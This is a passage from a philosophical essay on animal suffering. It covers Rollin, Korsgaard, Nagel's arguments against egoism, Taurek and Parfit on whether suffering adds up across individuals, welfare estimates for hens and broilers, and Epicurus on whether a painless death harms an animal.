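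Rollin goes into more detail about what can matter to animals. He thinks feeling pain is enough to give a creature moral claims on us, but not necessary. Borrowing an idea from Hume, he imagines animals that eat and run from danger because of "pangs of pleasure" rather than pain. What we did to them would still matter to them, just as losing a leg matters to a person who can't feel pain.

Rollin uses the term "negative mattering" for everything that harms an animal, including fear, loneliness and confinement, and "positive mattering" for what is good for it, such as security and freedom to move. He thinks what matters to an animal depends on its *telos*, Aristotle's term for its nature. A pig's telos includes digging with its snout and building nests, so a farm that prevents these activities harms the pig even if it feels no physical pain.

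Some of Rollin's examples suggest that pain isn't always what animals mind most. Cattle showed more signs of stress when they joined a herd of strangers than when they were shocked with an electric prod. Chickens will cross electrified grids to get outdoors. A friend of his took blood from a group of dogs every day, playing with each dog first and giving it a treat afterwards. One day a dog howled as she was leaving. She had forgotten to take his blood, so he had missed his game and his treat.

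In these cases, the animals' behaviour gives some evidence of what they mind. It is less clear that everything in an animal's nature matters to it. A pig that has never had earth to dig in may feel frustrated, or may not miss it. If the pig doesn't miss digging, it isn't suffering in that respect, but Rollin would still say that the farm has harmed it. An adviser who wanted only to reduce suffering would first need to find out whether the pig minds.

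### Eating animals

Korsgaard concludes that we should not eat animals, even if they are farmed humanely. She thinks a creature's good consists in functioning well as the kind of creature it is. Since functioning well is essentially the same as the creature's life, she regards life itself as good for the animal. She also opposes using animals in scientific experiments. She thinks we may keep pets and working animals only if this is compatible with their good and society doesn't leave them wholly at the mercy of individual people.

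Birch finds an unresolved tension in Korsgaard's view. Korsgaard allows people to neuter their pets, even if the pets are naturally inclined to raise young, because owners can provide effective substitutes for what the animals miss. Birch asks why a farmer who gives his animals good lives may not cut those lives short. One answer is that a neutered cat can still enjoy the substitutes, whereas nobody can give a slaughtered hen a substitute for the rest of her life. But this assumes that a hen loses something by dying painlessly, which Bentham, for example, denied.

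Someone who wanted only to minimise suffering would have no objection in principle to killing a hen painlessly, and would even prefer a farm with no hens. On Korsgaard's view, it is hard to see whom that would be better for, since the hens who would have lived there never exist. Like Brady, she also thinks there are some pains we should not wish to be without, such as grief for someone we love. Drugging a hen so heavily that she no longer minded her cage would not satisfy Korsgaard either, because the hen would still be unable to live well as a hen.

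Korsgaard and the utilitarians also disagree about wild animals. She says that utilitarian defenders of animals would have to favour eliminating predators if we knew how. She compares this to gentrification, in which richer newcomers replace the residents of a poor neighbourhood. The neighbourhood may improve, but its former residents are no better off. Likewise, replacing wild animals with others that suffer less does not help the animals we replace.

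A farmer who wants to relieve a lame hen's pain can follow Korsgaard as easily as Nagel. But if the farmer must choose between the cold outdoor range and the shed where one hen is badly pecked, Korsgaard can say only how good or bad each option would be for each hen. She can't say which is better overall, because she refuses to add goods across creatures.

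## Does my reason to end my pain give everyone a reason?

Nagel and Korsgaard think that everyone has a reason to want a lame hen's pain to stop. The egoist accepts that each person has a reason to end their own pain, but denies that this reason can also be a reason for anyone else.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a headache and a hen has a painful leg. If everyone has a reason to end their own pain, Ann has a reason to end her headache and Bob has a reason to end his. If everyone has a reason to end anyone's pain, Ann and Bob have four more reasons between them: each has a reason to help the other and a reason to help the hen. We can accept the first two reasons and deny the other four without contradicting ourselves. Similarly, everyone has a reason to brush their own teeth, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to brush everyone else's.

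John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Most philosophers think this inference is a mistake. Rachels quotes David Gauthier as saying that a hundred years of trying to avoid Mill's fallacy had not advanced utilitarianism "a single centimetre". Nagel came to accept that no completely general argument about reasons can show that what is bad for the one who has it is bad whoever has it. An argument that pain is bad whoever has it must therefore rely on something about pain in particular.

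### Four arguments from Nagel

Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute". He discusses four kinds of argument against it that he finds in Nagel's work, and thinks all but one "fail utterly". He had already examined much of the same reasoning in his dissertation.

One kind of argument appeals to reasons that don't mention anyone. If I am in agony, there is a reason to give me morphine, and Nagel says the reason is that the pain is awful, not that it is mine. Since "the pain is awful" doesn't mention me, it looks like a reason for anybody who has morphine to give me some. Rachels replies that "awful" may contain a hidden reference to me. Egoists can say that an awful pain just is one that is very bad for the person who has it, and Nagel merely assumes that they are wrong. Also, a reason that doesn't mention anyone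 may still not be a reason for everyone. For example, "the last bus leaves at ten" is a reason to hurry only for people who need the bus.

Carlson makes a similar objection to Nagel's example of the two burned men, and calls the step from equal awfulness to a shared reason a "quantum leap". If two farmers each owe a bank £10,000, their debts are equally large, but neither has to pay the other's. Likewise, even if two pains are equally awful for the people who have them, this doesn't show that either pain gives everyone a reason to end it. Carlson doesn't rule out something else showing it.

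The argument from dissociation begins with the observation that I can think about my headache without thinking of it as mine, and it seems no less dreadful. Nagel concludes that it is natural to regard the pain as bad in its own right. Rachels answers on the egoist's behalf that if I lost track of whose pain it was, I would only have lost track of whom it was dreadful for. Similarly, someone who finds a final demand for payment in the street, with the name torn off, can see that it is bad news without knowing whose, but it is still bad news only for whoever has to pay. Rachels adds that things would be different if a pain could be dreadful without belonging to any creature, but he thinks that is impossible.

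The argument from inability supposes that I *couldn't* think of the pain as mine. Nagel says that someone who had lost the idea of himself as one person among others could still tell immediately that his pain was bad. A hen may never have that idea, so Nagel's point is a good answer to anyone who thinks an animal needs a concept of itself before pain can be bad for it. But an egoist can accept that pain is bad for the hen whether or not she can think about herself, just as poison is bad for her whether or not she knows what it is.

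### The argument from introspection

The argument that Rachels thinks has some force is about how pain seems to the person who has it. In his dissertation, it goes roughly like this:

1. My most basic evidence that pain is bad comes from being in pain.
2. When I am in pain, what seems bad is the experience itself, and the fact that it is mine is incidental.
3. So my reason to end the pain is that this bad thing would stop.
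4. It would stop just as completely if someone else ended it.
5. So other people have a reason to end it too.

An egoist will reject step 2 and say that his reason is that *his* pain would stop. Sidgwick had allowed egoists to start from the conviction that they ought to aim at their own happiness. Rachels doesn't allow this, because he thinks that even an egoist should start from what it is like to be in pain, and that this experience doesn't support the egoist's claim that his reason depends on the pain being his.

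The fact that a pain seems simply bad may not be enough to show that everyone has a reason to end it. A woman who has never heard of time zones might look at the sun and judge that it is noon. Her judgement doesn't mention a place, but it is noon only where she is. Similarly, a headache could seem simply bad and yet be bad only for me. The arguments from dissociation and inability therefore fail, because I can judge that a pain is bad without thinking about myself, even if its badness depends on its being mine.

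The argument from introspection needs a stronger claim, that my reason to end my pain positively seems to have nothing to do with the pain's being mine. If that is how it seems to you, you have some evidence against egoism, just as the way things look is usually some evidence of how they are. If you notice only that the pain is bad, and have no impression either way about whether it matters whose it is, the argument gives you very little reason to reject egoism. Rachels hoped in his dissertation that the argument "beats the egoist on his home turf", but in his later article he claims only that it provides "some grounds" for rejecting egoism.

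Hookom (2011), in *But What Kind of Badness?*, thinks Nagel's defence of the badness of pain relies on an implausible account of how pain feels. He prefers a view he finds in Kant, that pain is bad for us because we happen not to like it. If that view is right, step 2 looks weaker, because the badness comes partly from my attitude to the sensation. But this doesn't make the egoist right, because my dislike of a pain could still give other people a reason to spare me from it.

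However, if my headache gives others a reason because I hate having it, pains are more like the pianist's ambition. She may hate failing just as much, and it is then unclear why her failure wouldn't give others a reason too. The philosopher Thomas Hill finds Nagel's contrast between pains and projects plausible in Nagel's own examples, but doubts that it holds in general.

### Knowing everything except who you are

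In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel had tried a more ambitious argument. He thought that anyone who recognised reasons to promote only his own interests failed to see other people as equally real. He abandoned the argument after the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon criticised it in 1974.

Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, tries to revive it. He imagines an observer who isn't anyone in particular but knows everything about everyone's experience, including that person A feels like A and person B feels like B. If this observer controlled what everybody did, it would have no reason to make A put A's happiness before B's. He then imagines that the observer jumps into A's mind. Thomas argues that it learns nothing by finding that it is now A, because it already knew that A feels like A. So it hasn't acquired a reason to put A first.

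Thomas admits that it makes no sense for a single "you" to move from the observer into A, but he thinks the argument can survive without that idea. A bigger problem is that finding out who you are often seems to matter a lot. Suppose you wake up in hospital knowing that the patient in bed 4 is about to have an operation without anaesthetic and the patient in bed 5 isn't. You know everything about both of them except which one you are. Discovering that you are in bed 4 would terrify you. Thomas could say that this shows only what frightens people, not what they have reason to prevent. But the egoist thinks this discovery gives you a special reason to stop the operation, and the thought experiment about the observer doesn't show that the egoist is wrong.

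### Reasons that people share

Some philosophers think the argument so far has overlooked reasons that are neither private nor independent of everyone's point of view. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, points out that "a reason for everyone" can mean two things. According to what she calls objective realism, the badness of pain gives everyone a reason, and would exist even if nobody could respond to it. According to intersubjectivism, which she prefers, one individual's reason becomes a reason for others because of the attitude they take towards each other.

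Korsgaard thinks Nagel's position isn't fully consistent. Nagel says that if cockroaches can't think about what they should do, there is nothing they should do, which suggests there are reasons only where there are creatures who can recognise them. But he also says that suffering is bad, and not just for the sufferer. If he means this as an objective realist would, an animal's pain would give rise to reasons even in a world where no one could recognise them.

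Intersubjectivism makes it easier to understand how your pain could give me a reason, because I only have to regard you as someone whose reasons count, rather than detect a special property of your pain from outside. In later work, Korsgaard argued that reasons can't be essentially private, because people exchange and share them. Rachels replies that this may mean only that people explain their motives to each other, which an egoist can do as well as anyone. If a worker tells the farmer why she needs Friday off, he may be moved to give it to her, but it doesn't follow that he had a reason to do so before he was moved.

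Korsgaard also asks why everyone should share the same reasons if reasons come from human relationships. Our common humanity is one source of them, but she thinks friendships, marriages and local communities may be others. A hen has none of these connections with a stranger in another country. In her 1993 paper, Korsgaard says that in the basic moral situation "we do something together", and people do little together with hens. Her later argument in *Fellow Creatures* includes hens because it is based on the claims we make on one another as creatures that can be hurt. Without something like that argument, intersubjectivism explains what strangers owe each other better than what they owe a hen.

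### What evolution can explain

Anyone who argues that pain is bad because it seems bad has to consider why it seems that way. An animal that minds being burned is more likely to survive than one that doesn't, so natural selection would have led animals to treat pain as bad whether or not it is.

The philosopher Sharon Street used this kind of explanation in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) to argue against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. If evolution shaped our attitudes without regard to such facts, a match between the two would be an extraordinary coincidence. A realist could reply that perceiving what was really good and bad helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Street thinks a better explanation is that certain attitudes helped them do so whether or not the attitudes were true.

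Street applies the same reasoning to pain. If pain is by definition a sensation that a creature is disposed to avoid, its badness seems to depend on the creature's attitude. If pain is instead a sensation defined independently of that attitude, a realist has to explain why evolution happened to make us dislike the sensation that is really bad.

Rachels thinks that explanations of this kind can count against a belief but don't by themselves require us to abandon it. They are most damaging to appeals to self-evidence, since a belief may feel self-evident only because it was useful. Nagel says it is self-evident that pain is bad whoever has it, so he can't ignore these explanations. But natural selection explains the egoist's conviction at least as well. An egoist who thinks he has a reason to promote his own good regardless of what he wants is also a realist, so Street's argument applies to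 him too.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used this asymmetry to reply to Street in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). Evolution readily explains why people care most about themselves, their relatives and those who can return a favour. It is much harder to see how it could have favoured Sidgwick's principle that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we came to accept the principle by reasoning, which evolved because it was useful but also lets us discover truths that have no evolutionary use, such as those of advanced mathematics. They conclude that Street's argument undermines egoism but not impartial concern.

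This is a good reply to an egoist who appeals to evolution, but it defends only part of what Nagel needs. Sidgwick's principle is that we should give the same weight to everyone's good. It doesn't imply that pain is bad for anyone, and the belief that pain is bad is the one evolution explains most easily. A realist could answer that natural selection explains why burns hurt, but that our reason for thinking the pain is bad is that we have felt it. Street would say that natural selection also explains why the pain strikes us as bad. Her argument threatens Korsgaard's intersubjectivism less, because that view doesn't claim that values exist independently of the creatures who have them.

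### How separate people are

Derek Parfit doubted that the distinction between individuals is as fundamental as Sidgwick's egoist claims. He argued that a person consists of such things as a body, memories and character traits, connected over time, with no separate, soul-like thing in addition. He said that believing this made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

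Parfit also compared "I" with "now". Most people think it unreasonable to ignore a future toothache merely because it isn't happening now. If a pain matters no less when it isn't happening now, perhaps it also matters no less when it isn't happening to me. Rachels finds this comparison too formal to be persuasive as it stands. An egoist can also reply that he cares about a future toothache because it will be his.

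Parfit's account of persons weakens that answer. If the toothache will be mine only because of physical and mental connections, the egoist has to explain why those connections should decide whether I have a reason to prevent it. I may share few memories with myself at ninety, and this may weaken my reason to care about my future. But it doesn't automatically give me a reason to care about anyone else's future, such as that of a hen, with whom I share no memories.

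The philosopher David Brink thinks that because people are separate, it is unreasonable to expect one of them to make a sacrifice without compensation. Rachels asks why the separateness of the sexes wouldn't equally make it unreasonable for a man to make sacrifices that don't benefit men. The cases differ, since someone who visits the dentist later gets the benefit himself, whereas a man who makes a sacrifice for other men may get nothing. But the disagreement between the egoist and his opponents is about whether it matters that the same individual gets the benefit.

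Rachels and Alter (2005), in *Nothing matters in survival*, argue that nothing about my continuing to exist justifies any special concern for myself. Their argument doesn't depend on Parfit's account of persons. They think the usual arguments for special concern fail, and that we should then prefer the simpler view, which does without it. An egoist might reply that egoism is simple too, since it requires each person to promote only one individual's good.

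A more radical suggestion is that there is only one self. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, and you seem to stay where you are. You also seem to stay there when he swaps the second quarter, then the third and the fourth. Yet the result is the same as if he had exchanged the two brains whole, in which case you would seem to have moved.

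Zuboff concludes that a single subject was in both places all along. He then argues that changing the contents of an experience doesn't change who has it either, so every conscious being is the same person. Parfit's account suggests a less drastic answer to the puzzle about the brains. Once we know which pieces went where and how they are connected, there may be no further fact about where "you" ended up.

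Zuboff also has a statistical argument. He estimates that about 200 million sperm compete at each conception. If you could have come only from one particular sperm, and each of your parents likewise, the odds against your existing were roughly 8 million billion billion to one, before counting your grandparents. If you would have been whoever was born, your existence took no luck. Zuboff compares this with waking up in a huge hotel full of drugged sleepers. If you don't know whether the organisers decided to wake everyone or only a very few, being awake is strong evidence that they woke everyone.

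In Closer To Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism*, Robert Lawrence Kuhn objects that only people who came into existence can wonder why they did, though he says he isn't comfortable relying on this. Zuboff replies that it doesn't explain why *you* are one of them. A better objection is that the sleepers in the hotel exist before anyone wakes them, but on the ordinary view you didn't exist before your conception, so you weren't a contestant who would have lost if a different sperm had won.

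If Zuboff were right, the egoist's principle and Nagel's would have the same practical consequences, because everyone has a reason to end their own pain and the hen's pain would be everyone's own. Zuboff accepts that concern for others would then be a wider form of self-interest, and that altruism would be impossible. He adds that evolution would have led us to believe in separate selves whether or not there are any, because creatures that plan for their own futures survive. That may explain why his view is so hard to believe, but it isn't evidence for the view. Ewing's complaint about egoism would also apply to Zuboff's view. The reason the worker shouldn't kick the lame bird is what the kick would do to the bird, and telling him that he is the bird seems beside the point.

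### What could change anyone's mind

Someone who agrees with Nagel should be less confident if careful attention to pain shows that it is bad but not whether it matters whose it is. Street's explanation should also make them less confident, unless they can say why our sense that pain is bad is likely to be right. A convincing account of what persons are would help the egoist if it showed that the boundary between them justifies special concern, but pointing out that people are separate isn't enough.

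An egoist should be less confident in his view if, the next time he is in severe pain, it seems not to matter to why the pain should stop that the pain is his. But if it still seems obvious to him that only his own pain can give him a reason, there may be nothing more to say to him. Nagel may likewise have little more to say when someone asks why the awfulness of a pain should matter to anyone else.

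The two views are not equally believable, however. Rachels points out that egoism implies that my suffering would not in itself give you any reason not to torture me. Most people are far more certain that this is false than of any theory about selves or reasons. An egoist can consistently accept the implication, but anyone who rejects it already believes that one individual's pain can give another a reason.

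## Can suffering be added up across animals?

If Nagel is right, each hen's pain gives everyone a reason to end it. Minimising suffering also requires adding pains together, because many choices help some animals and leave others in pain, and the aim is to choose the option that leaves the smallest total. Korsgaard refuses to add suffering across creatures, and the philosopher John Taurek doubted that such a sum means anything.

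### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a drug that six strangers will die without. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

People who would save five people rather than one usually say that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks whom they are worse for. Each of the five would lose only his own life, and the other four deaths would not make his loss any greater. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, Taurek would save five rather than one, because he would care about their value to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, so he does not add the five losses together.

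Taurek makes the same point about pain. Suppose you could spare a stranger a minor pain by accepting a much worse one yourself. Taurek sees no reason why you should, even if doing so would spare each of many strangers the same minor pain. He argues that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine, so you should compare your pain with that of any one of them.

Taurek writes about people, but animals mind their pain too. Suppose a farm worker has one dose of painkiller left, enough for one lame turkey or five lame hens, and all six birds are in equal pain. On Taurek's view, she has no more reason to treat the hens than the turkey. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, notes that Taurek doesn't say anyone *must* flip a coin. The worker may simply choose the turkey or the hens, but she may not treat one hen and throw the rest of the dose away.

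### Whether more sufferers means more suffering

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) argues that someone might reasonably decide that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine, because she would suffer more in total, though no moment would be as bad as the migraine. He thinks that if fifty people each had one of these headaches, there would be about as much suffering, in exactly the same sense. If so, anyone who understands how suffering adds up within one life also understands how it adds up across several.

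The writer C. S. Lewis denied that suffering can be added up across individuals. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, he wrote, nobody in the room suffers 2*x*, so a million fellow sufferers add no more pain. Parfit asks why Lewis requires one person to feel the whole sum but doesn't also require that person to feel it all at one time. If he did, a toothache that lasted a week would involve no more suffering than one that lasted a minute.

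In a reply to Parfit, published posthumously in 2021, Taurek wrote that he suspected a "metaphysical fiction" in adding up pain across individuals, which he thought we can't do at all. One defence is that a person who has five headaches goes through all five, whereas if five people have one each, nobody goes through five. But this doesn't show that there is no more pain when five people have a headache than when one does. If ten millimetres of rain fall on each of five fields, no field gets fifty millimetres, but more rain has fallen than if only one field had got wet.

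Whether the larger amount is *morally* worse is a separate question. Parfit suspects that Lewis confused the two questions, and that Taurek may mean only that pains in different lives can't together make an outcome worse. This moral claim is harder to refute, and the example of the headaches and the migraine makes it attractive, because many people would spare one person a terrible pain rather than spare any number of people a trivial one.

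Parfit offers other explanations for that reaction, one of which is that we may want to help whoever would otherwise be worst off. He tests this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but without help they would all end up blind and arthritic, so no one would be worse off than the others. If we now want to help the larger group, our earlier reaction came from concern for the worst off, not from an objection to adding up suffering.

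Or perhaps one animal's claim to help can be more urgent even if meeting it doesn't lead to the better outcome. A farmer could then treat one hen in agony before any number of slightly chilly ones, while admitting that enough chilly hens would be worse overall. Someone who wants to minimise suffering can't use this explanation, because they choose what to do by its outcome.

Taurek also argues that if the one person, whom he calls David, owned the drug, David could keep it without wronging the other five. He infers that a third party may give it to David too. Parfit replies that David may favour his own life because it is *his*, a reason that does not apply to a third party. Taurek accepts that, by his reasoning, he may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, but most readers will find it easier to reject the reasoning than to accept that conclusion.

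### Scores that cannot be added

A person who agrees with Taurek still needs some way to say that treating two hens is better than treating only one of them. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, supplies one by giving each outcome a separate score for each individual. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose a vet is choosing among three ways to treat three equally lame hens, and that 1 means relief and 0 means none:

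| Option | Dot | Elsie | Fern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Dot and Elsie | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Treat Dot only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat Fern only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Treating Dot and Elsie is better than treating Dot alone, since Elsie gains and nobody loses. Neither option is better than treating Fern, because Fern would lose. So treating Dot is no worse than treating Fern, and treating Fern is no worse than treating Dot and Elsie, but treating Dot is worse than treating Dot and Elsie. This breaks a rule that Mogensen relied on in his argument about tortured lives, that if A is at least as good as B, which is at least as good as C, then A must also be at least as good as C.

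Some of Taurek's defenders try to keep the rule by ranking "treat Dot only" last, because it leaves Elsie in pain for no reason. Muñoz thinks this gives strange results. If a drug could save either a hundred people or one other person, saving ninety-nine of the hundred would be worse than saving the one, because the hundredth person's death would be needless. He also gives a five-option case in which every option that causes the trouble involves a needless death, so the defence doesn't work there.

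He doesn't think breaking the rule makes the view nonsense. You might like coffee and tea equally, and like slightly better coffee more than ordinary coffee, without preferring the better coffee to tea. Taurek's view is odder because no improvement is ever large enough, so even relieving a million hens is not better than relieving Fern.

Muñoz describes a more moderate version, in which the numbers count once the difference passes some margin. If the margin were ten, the worker could still treat the turkey instead of the five hens, but she would have to treat a hundred hens instead of the turkey. Farms and food companies make decisions that affect thousands or millions of birds, so this version would usually give the same answers as ordinary addition when the harms are similar.

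### Equality and fairness

Parfit ends his reply to Taurek with an appeal to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek had also appealed to equality, since flipping a coin gives everyone the same chance of being saved. Muñoz thinks neither appeal works and compares the two views to voting rules. Majority rule gives everyone one vote, while a unanimity rule gives everyone one veto. Both rules treat voters as equals, because neither depends on which voter is which, but five people can outvote one only under majority rule.

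The philosopher Frances Kamm argued that equality requires more than this. If we must choose between two people and a third joins one side, ignoring the third seems to treat her as though she weren't there. Muñoz replies that a two-thirds majority rule can also leave a tie unbroken when one voter changes sides, and nobody thinks that rule treats voters unequally.

A recent argument is meant to show that fairness favours the larger group even if we never add up benefits. If the worker treats the turkey, one bird gets all the relief and five get none, whereas if she treats the hens, five birds get 20% of the relief each and one gets none. The Gini coefficient, which economists often use to measure inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one individual in a large group has everything. Here it is 5/6 if she treats the turkey and only 1/6 if she treats the hens.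 The argument also explains why tossing a coin seems more reasonable when the choice is between 100 people and 101, since the two distributions are then almost equally unequal.

However, this result depends on the measure. The variance, which averages the squared distances from the mean, is 5/36 whichever birds she treats. Equality alone also doesn't explain why she should treat any of them, because leaving all six in pain would be perfectly equal. A defender can say that we also want each bird to be free of pain, and that spreading the relief widely is the fairest way to act on that wish. Someone who agrees with Taurek could accept this without believing that the birds' pain adds up to a total. But the argument applies only to harms of about the same size, so the worker can't use it to decide whether to treat one hen's agony or five hens' mild discomfort.

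### A donor with ten dollars

A critic of effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with available resources, started a long online debate by applying Taurek's argument to charity. In the critic's example, a donor with $10 can either spare Bob a very painful disease or give to a more effective charity and spare both Amy and Susie an equally painful one. The critic thought that reason and empathy favoured tossing a coin to decide whom to help, because Bob would feel all of his own pain but nobody would feel Amy's and Susie's pain combined.

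One opponent replied that if none of the three knew who would be on which side, they would all agree in advance to help the larger group, because each would then have a two-thirds chance of relief, compared with one half if they tossed a coin. The critic answered that Bob had never had an equal chance of being in Amy's position, so an agreement based on that assumption was no reason to abandon him. Another opponent said that imagining this ignorance was only a way to make people consider everyone equally, whatever their real chances.

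Taurek had discussed a similar agreement. Islanders who buy a rescue ship together might all agree that it should save as many people as possible, if nobody knows where on the island they will be when a volcano erupts. That rule gives each of them the best chance of being rescued. But if most of them live permanently in the north, the few in the south have no such reason to agree. Taurek can therefore accept a rule of saving more people when it is in everyone's interest to agree to it in advance, without thinking that many deaths are worse than one.

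The critic and the opponent disagreed more clearly about a harder case. The donor can either save Bob from burning to death, or save Amy from burning to death and also cure Susie's sore throat. The critic thought it wrong to deny Bob any chance of rescue because of a sore throat. The opponent thought it obvious that the donor should help Amy and Susie, and asked what anyone gains from giving the worse outcome a chance. Even people who add up suffering may feel uneasy about choosing whom to save on the basis of a sore throat, though it is hard to see what Bob gains from a chance of rescue if he is not then rescued.

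If the critic is right, effective altruists can't rank charities just by how many individuals they help. They can still prefer a charity that would help the same individuals more, or help others in addition. Many campaigns for farm animals also benefit birds that haven't hatched yet, and no donor knows which of them will get the worst injuries. A donor can ask which campaign would most improve the prospects of any given bird, much as the islanders could before they knew where they would be. That doesn't help the donor choose between a campaign for hens and one for pigs, because the two campaigns don't affect the prospects of the same animal.

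### Reforms that need no total

In her interview with Erich, Korsgaard explained why adding seems natural. If we can do something good for Jack alone or for both Jack and Jill, everybody prefers to benefit both. The problem arises when we have to harm one person to benefit another. If Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than she does, a utilitarian would take it from her and give it to him. Korsgaard thinks this is better for Jack and worse for Jill, "and that's all". A utilitarian could reply that taking people's cars tends to make everyone anxious, but Korsgaard's point applies even if it doesn't.

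If a farmer puts carprofen in every lame bird's feed, the drug helps each of them and leaves no bird worse off, so we can call this an improvement without adding up suffering across the birds. The farmer has to pay for the drug, but we can compare his small loss with the pain of any one bird, as Taurek recommends. Many reforms similarly cost each farmer or shopper something but spare each animal something much worse.

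Moving hens out of cages is almost as simple. The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, estimates how long animals spend in pain at each of four intensities. Animals can mostly ignore annoying pain. Hurtful pain interferes with normal activities, disabling pain prevents most of them, and excruciating pain is unbearable even briefly. For each injury, illness or frustrated need, the researchers estimate how long each stage lasts, how likely each intensity is during it, and what share of animals the problem affects. They then multiply these figures and add up the hours at each intensity.

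Suppose a broken keel causes 40 hours of disabling pain and 300 hours of hurtful pain, and half the hens in a flock break theirs. The fractures then add an average of 20 hours of disabling pain and 150 hours of hurtful pain to each hen's life. The researchers make the same calculation for other problems, including the frustration of a caged hen that can't build a nest, which they count as pain.

They estimate that, compared with a hen in a conventional cage, a hen in an aviary (an indoor system without cages) avoids at least 275 hours of disabling pain over her laying life, or more than eleven full days. She also avoids about 2,313 hours of hurtful pain and 4,645 hours of annoying pain.

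These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of how much a condition hurts, because hens can't report their pain. They also leave out pleasure, so they don't show whether hens in either system have good lives. But we can compare the systems without deciding how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain, because hens in the aviary spend less time in pain at all three intensities. If a reform reduced disabling pain but increased annoying pain, we would need either an exchange rate between them or a lexical threshold that gave priority to reducing the worst pain.

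The figures are averages, which the researchers calculated by adding across hens. Some birds will fare worse in an aviary, for instance because others peck them. Someone who rejects totals can still use the averages to estimate what any one hen can expect. A farmer choosing a home for a single hen, without knowing whether she would fare worse there, would have good reason to choose the aviary. He could reason the same way about each of the other hens.

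### One steer or two hundred chickens

It is harder to avoid a total when someone replaces beef with chicken. A steer is a castrated male raised for beef. Taking round figures close to American averages, suppose that a steer yields a 400 kg carcass at about 18 months old, and a broiler yields a 2 kg carcass at about 45 days. Replacing the steer then takes 200 chickens, which between them live for far longer than he does:

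| | One steer | 200 chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Days of life | 540 | 200 × 45 = 9,000 |
| Weight for the species | 0.515 | 0.332 |
| Weighted days | 278 | 2,988 |

If a day on the farm is equally bad for a steer and a chicken, the chickens suffer almost 17 times as much in total. But a steer might be able to suffer more intensely. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to allow for this by estimating each species' "welfare range", the distance between the best and worst experiences it can have, with the human range set at 1. Its researchers looked for behavioural and biological traits that may indicate a capacity for more intense feelings, and combined them using several models.

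Their middle estimates are 0.332 for chickens and 0.515 for pigs. They gave no figure for cattle, so the table uses the pig figure instead. With these weights, the chickens' total is still almost 11 times the steer's.

The researchers' estimates for chickens range from 0.002 to 0.869. If the steer's weight stays at 0.515, the totals are equal when a chicken's weight is about 0.03, and the steer's total is about 15 times the chickens' when a chicken's weight is 0.002. But the true weights may well rise and fall together, since most reasons for thinking a chicken feels very little would also apply to some extent to a steer. The conclusion fails only if a day is at least 17 times as bad for the steer as for a chicken.

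The weights rest on the assumptions that only good and bad feelings matter to an animal's welfare and that observable traits are a fair guide to how intense those feelings are. Korsgaard would object to using the weights to rank creatures by importance. She could accept that one experience is worse for a steer than another is for a chicken, but not that 200 chickens' experiences together outweigh the steer's.

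The table also assumes that the animals' days are bad. Norwood, unlike Shields, thought that American broilers have lives worth living. If he is right, then on the total view 9,000 days of chicken life may be a reason to eat more chicken. Someone who counts only suffering will reject that conclusion, but still needs to know how much of each day the animals spend suffering.

A shopper who agrees with Taurek would compare one steer with one chicken. If the chicken has the worse life, she has a reason to choose beef without adding anything up. If the steer has the worse life, she has a reason to choose chicken, even if 200 birds suffer almost as badly as he does. Refusing to add makes the greatest difference in cases like this. The fairness argument is little help here, because her choice affects how many animals farmers will breed, not how relief is shared among animals that already exist.

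Beef also causes much more greenhouse gas than chicken, and these emissions harm people and wild animals. In an online discussion of the same comparison, one participant cited a calculation that valued a unit of animal welfare at a twentieth of a unit of human welfare. Even then, a tonne of carbon dioxide would have to do more than $7,000 of damage before cutting back on beef became more important than cutting back on poultry. The US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a figure of $190. The calculation left out wild animals, and including them could change the answer in either direction. Someone who replaces both meats with beans avoids the trade-off between beef and chicken.

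## Does a painless death harm an animal?

A shopper who compares the suffering of one steer with that of 200 chickens leaves out the killing itself. If only suffering counts, the killing need not matter. Bentham defended eating animals in the same 1789 passage where he asked whether they can suffer. He argued that "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse", and that death at human hands usually is, and always could be, quicker and less painful than death in nature.

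Comparing a painless death with death in the wild makes more sense for a deer than for a cow, because a cow that the farmer decides not to kill normally goes on living at the farm. Even a deer that would eventually die more painfully in the wild might have several good years first.

Suppose a healthy, contented cow can expect ten more good years. One night the farmer kills her with an injection so gentle that she doesn't wake. She feels no fear, and no other animal misses her. Slaughterhouses don't work like this, but the example lets us consider her death separately from pain.

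Someone who wants only to minimise suffering has to say that nothing bad has happened to the cow. They may even be glad, since she would probably have had some pain in those ten years. Many people think about pets in a similar way. In an essay republished by Big Think, Anna Charlton and Gary Francione note that animal shelters kill unwanted cats and dogs by injection, and that most people don't object if a trained person does it without causing suffering. Charlton and Francione think most people are wrong.

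### Whether the dead can lose anything

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. He thought that everything good or bad for us consists in what we feel. A cow killed by a painless injection feels nothing afterwards, so on his view there is no time at which she is worse off. The same argument applies to a person who dies in their sleep.

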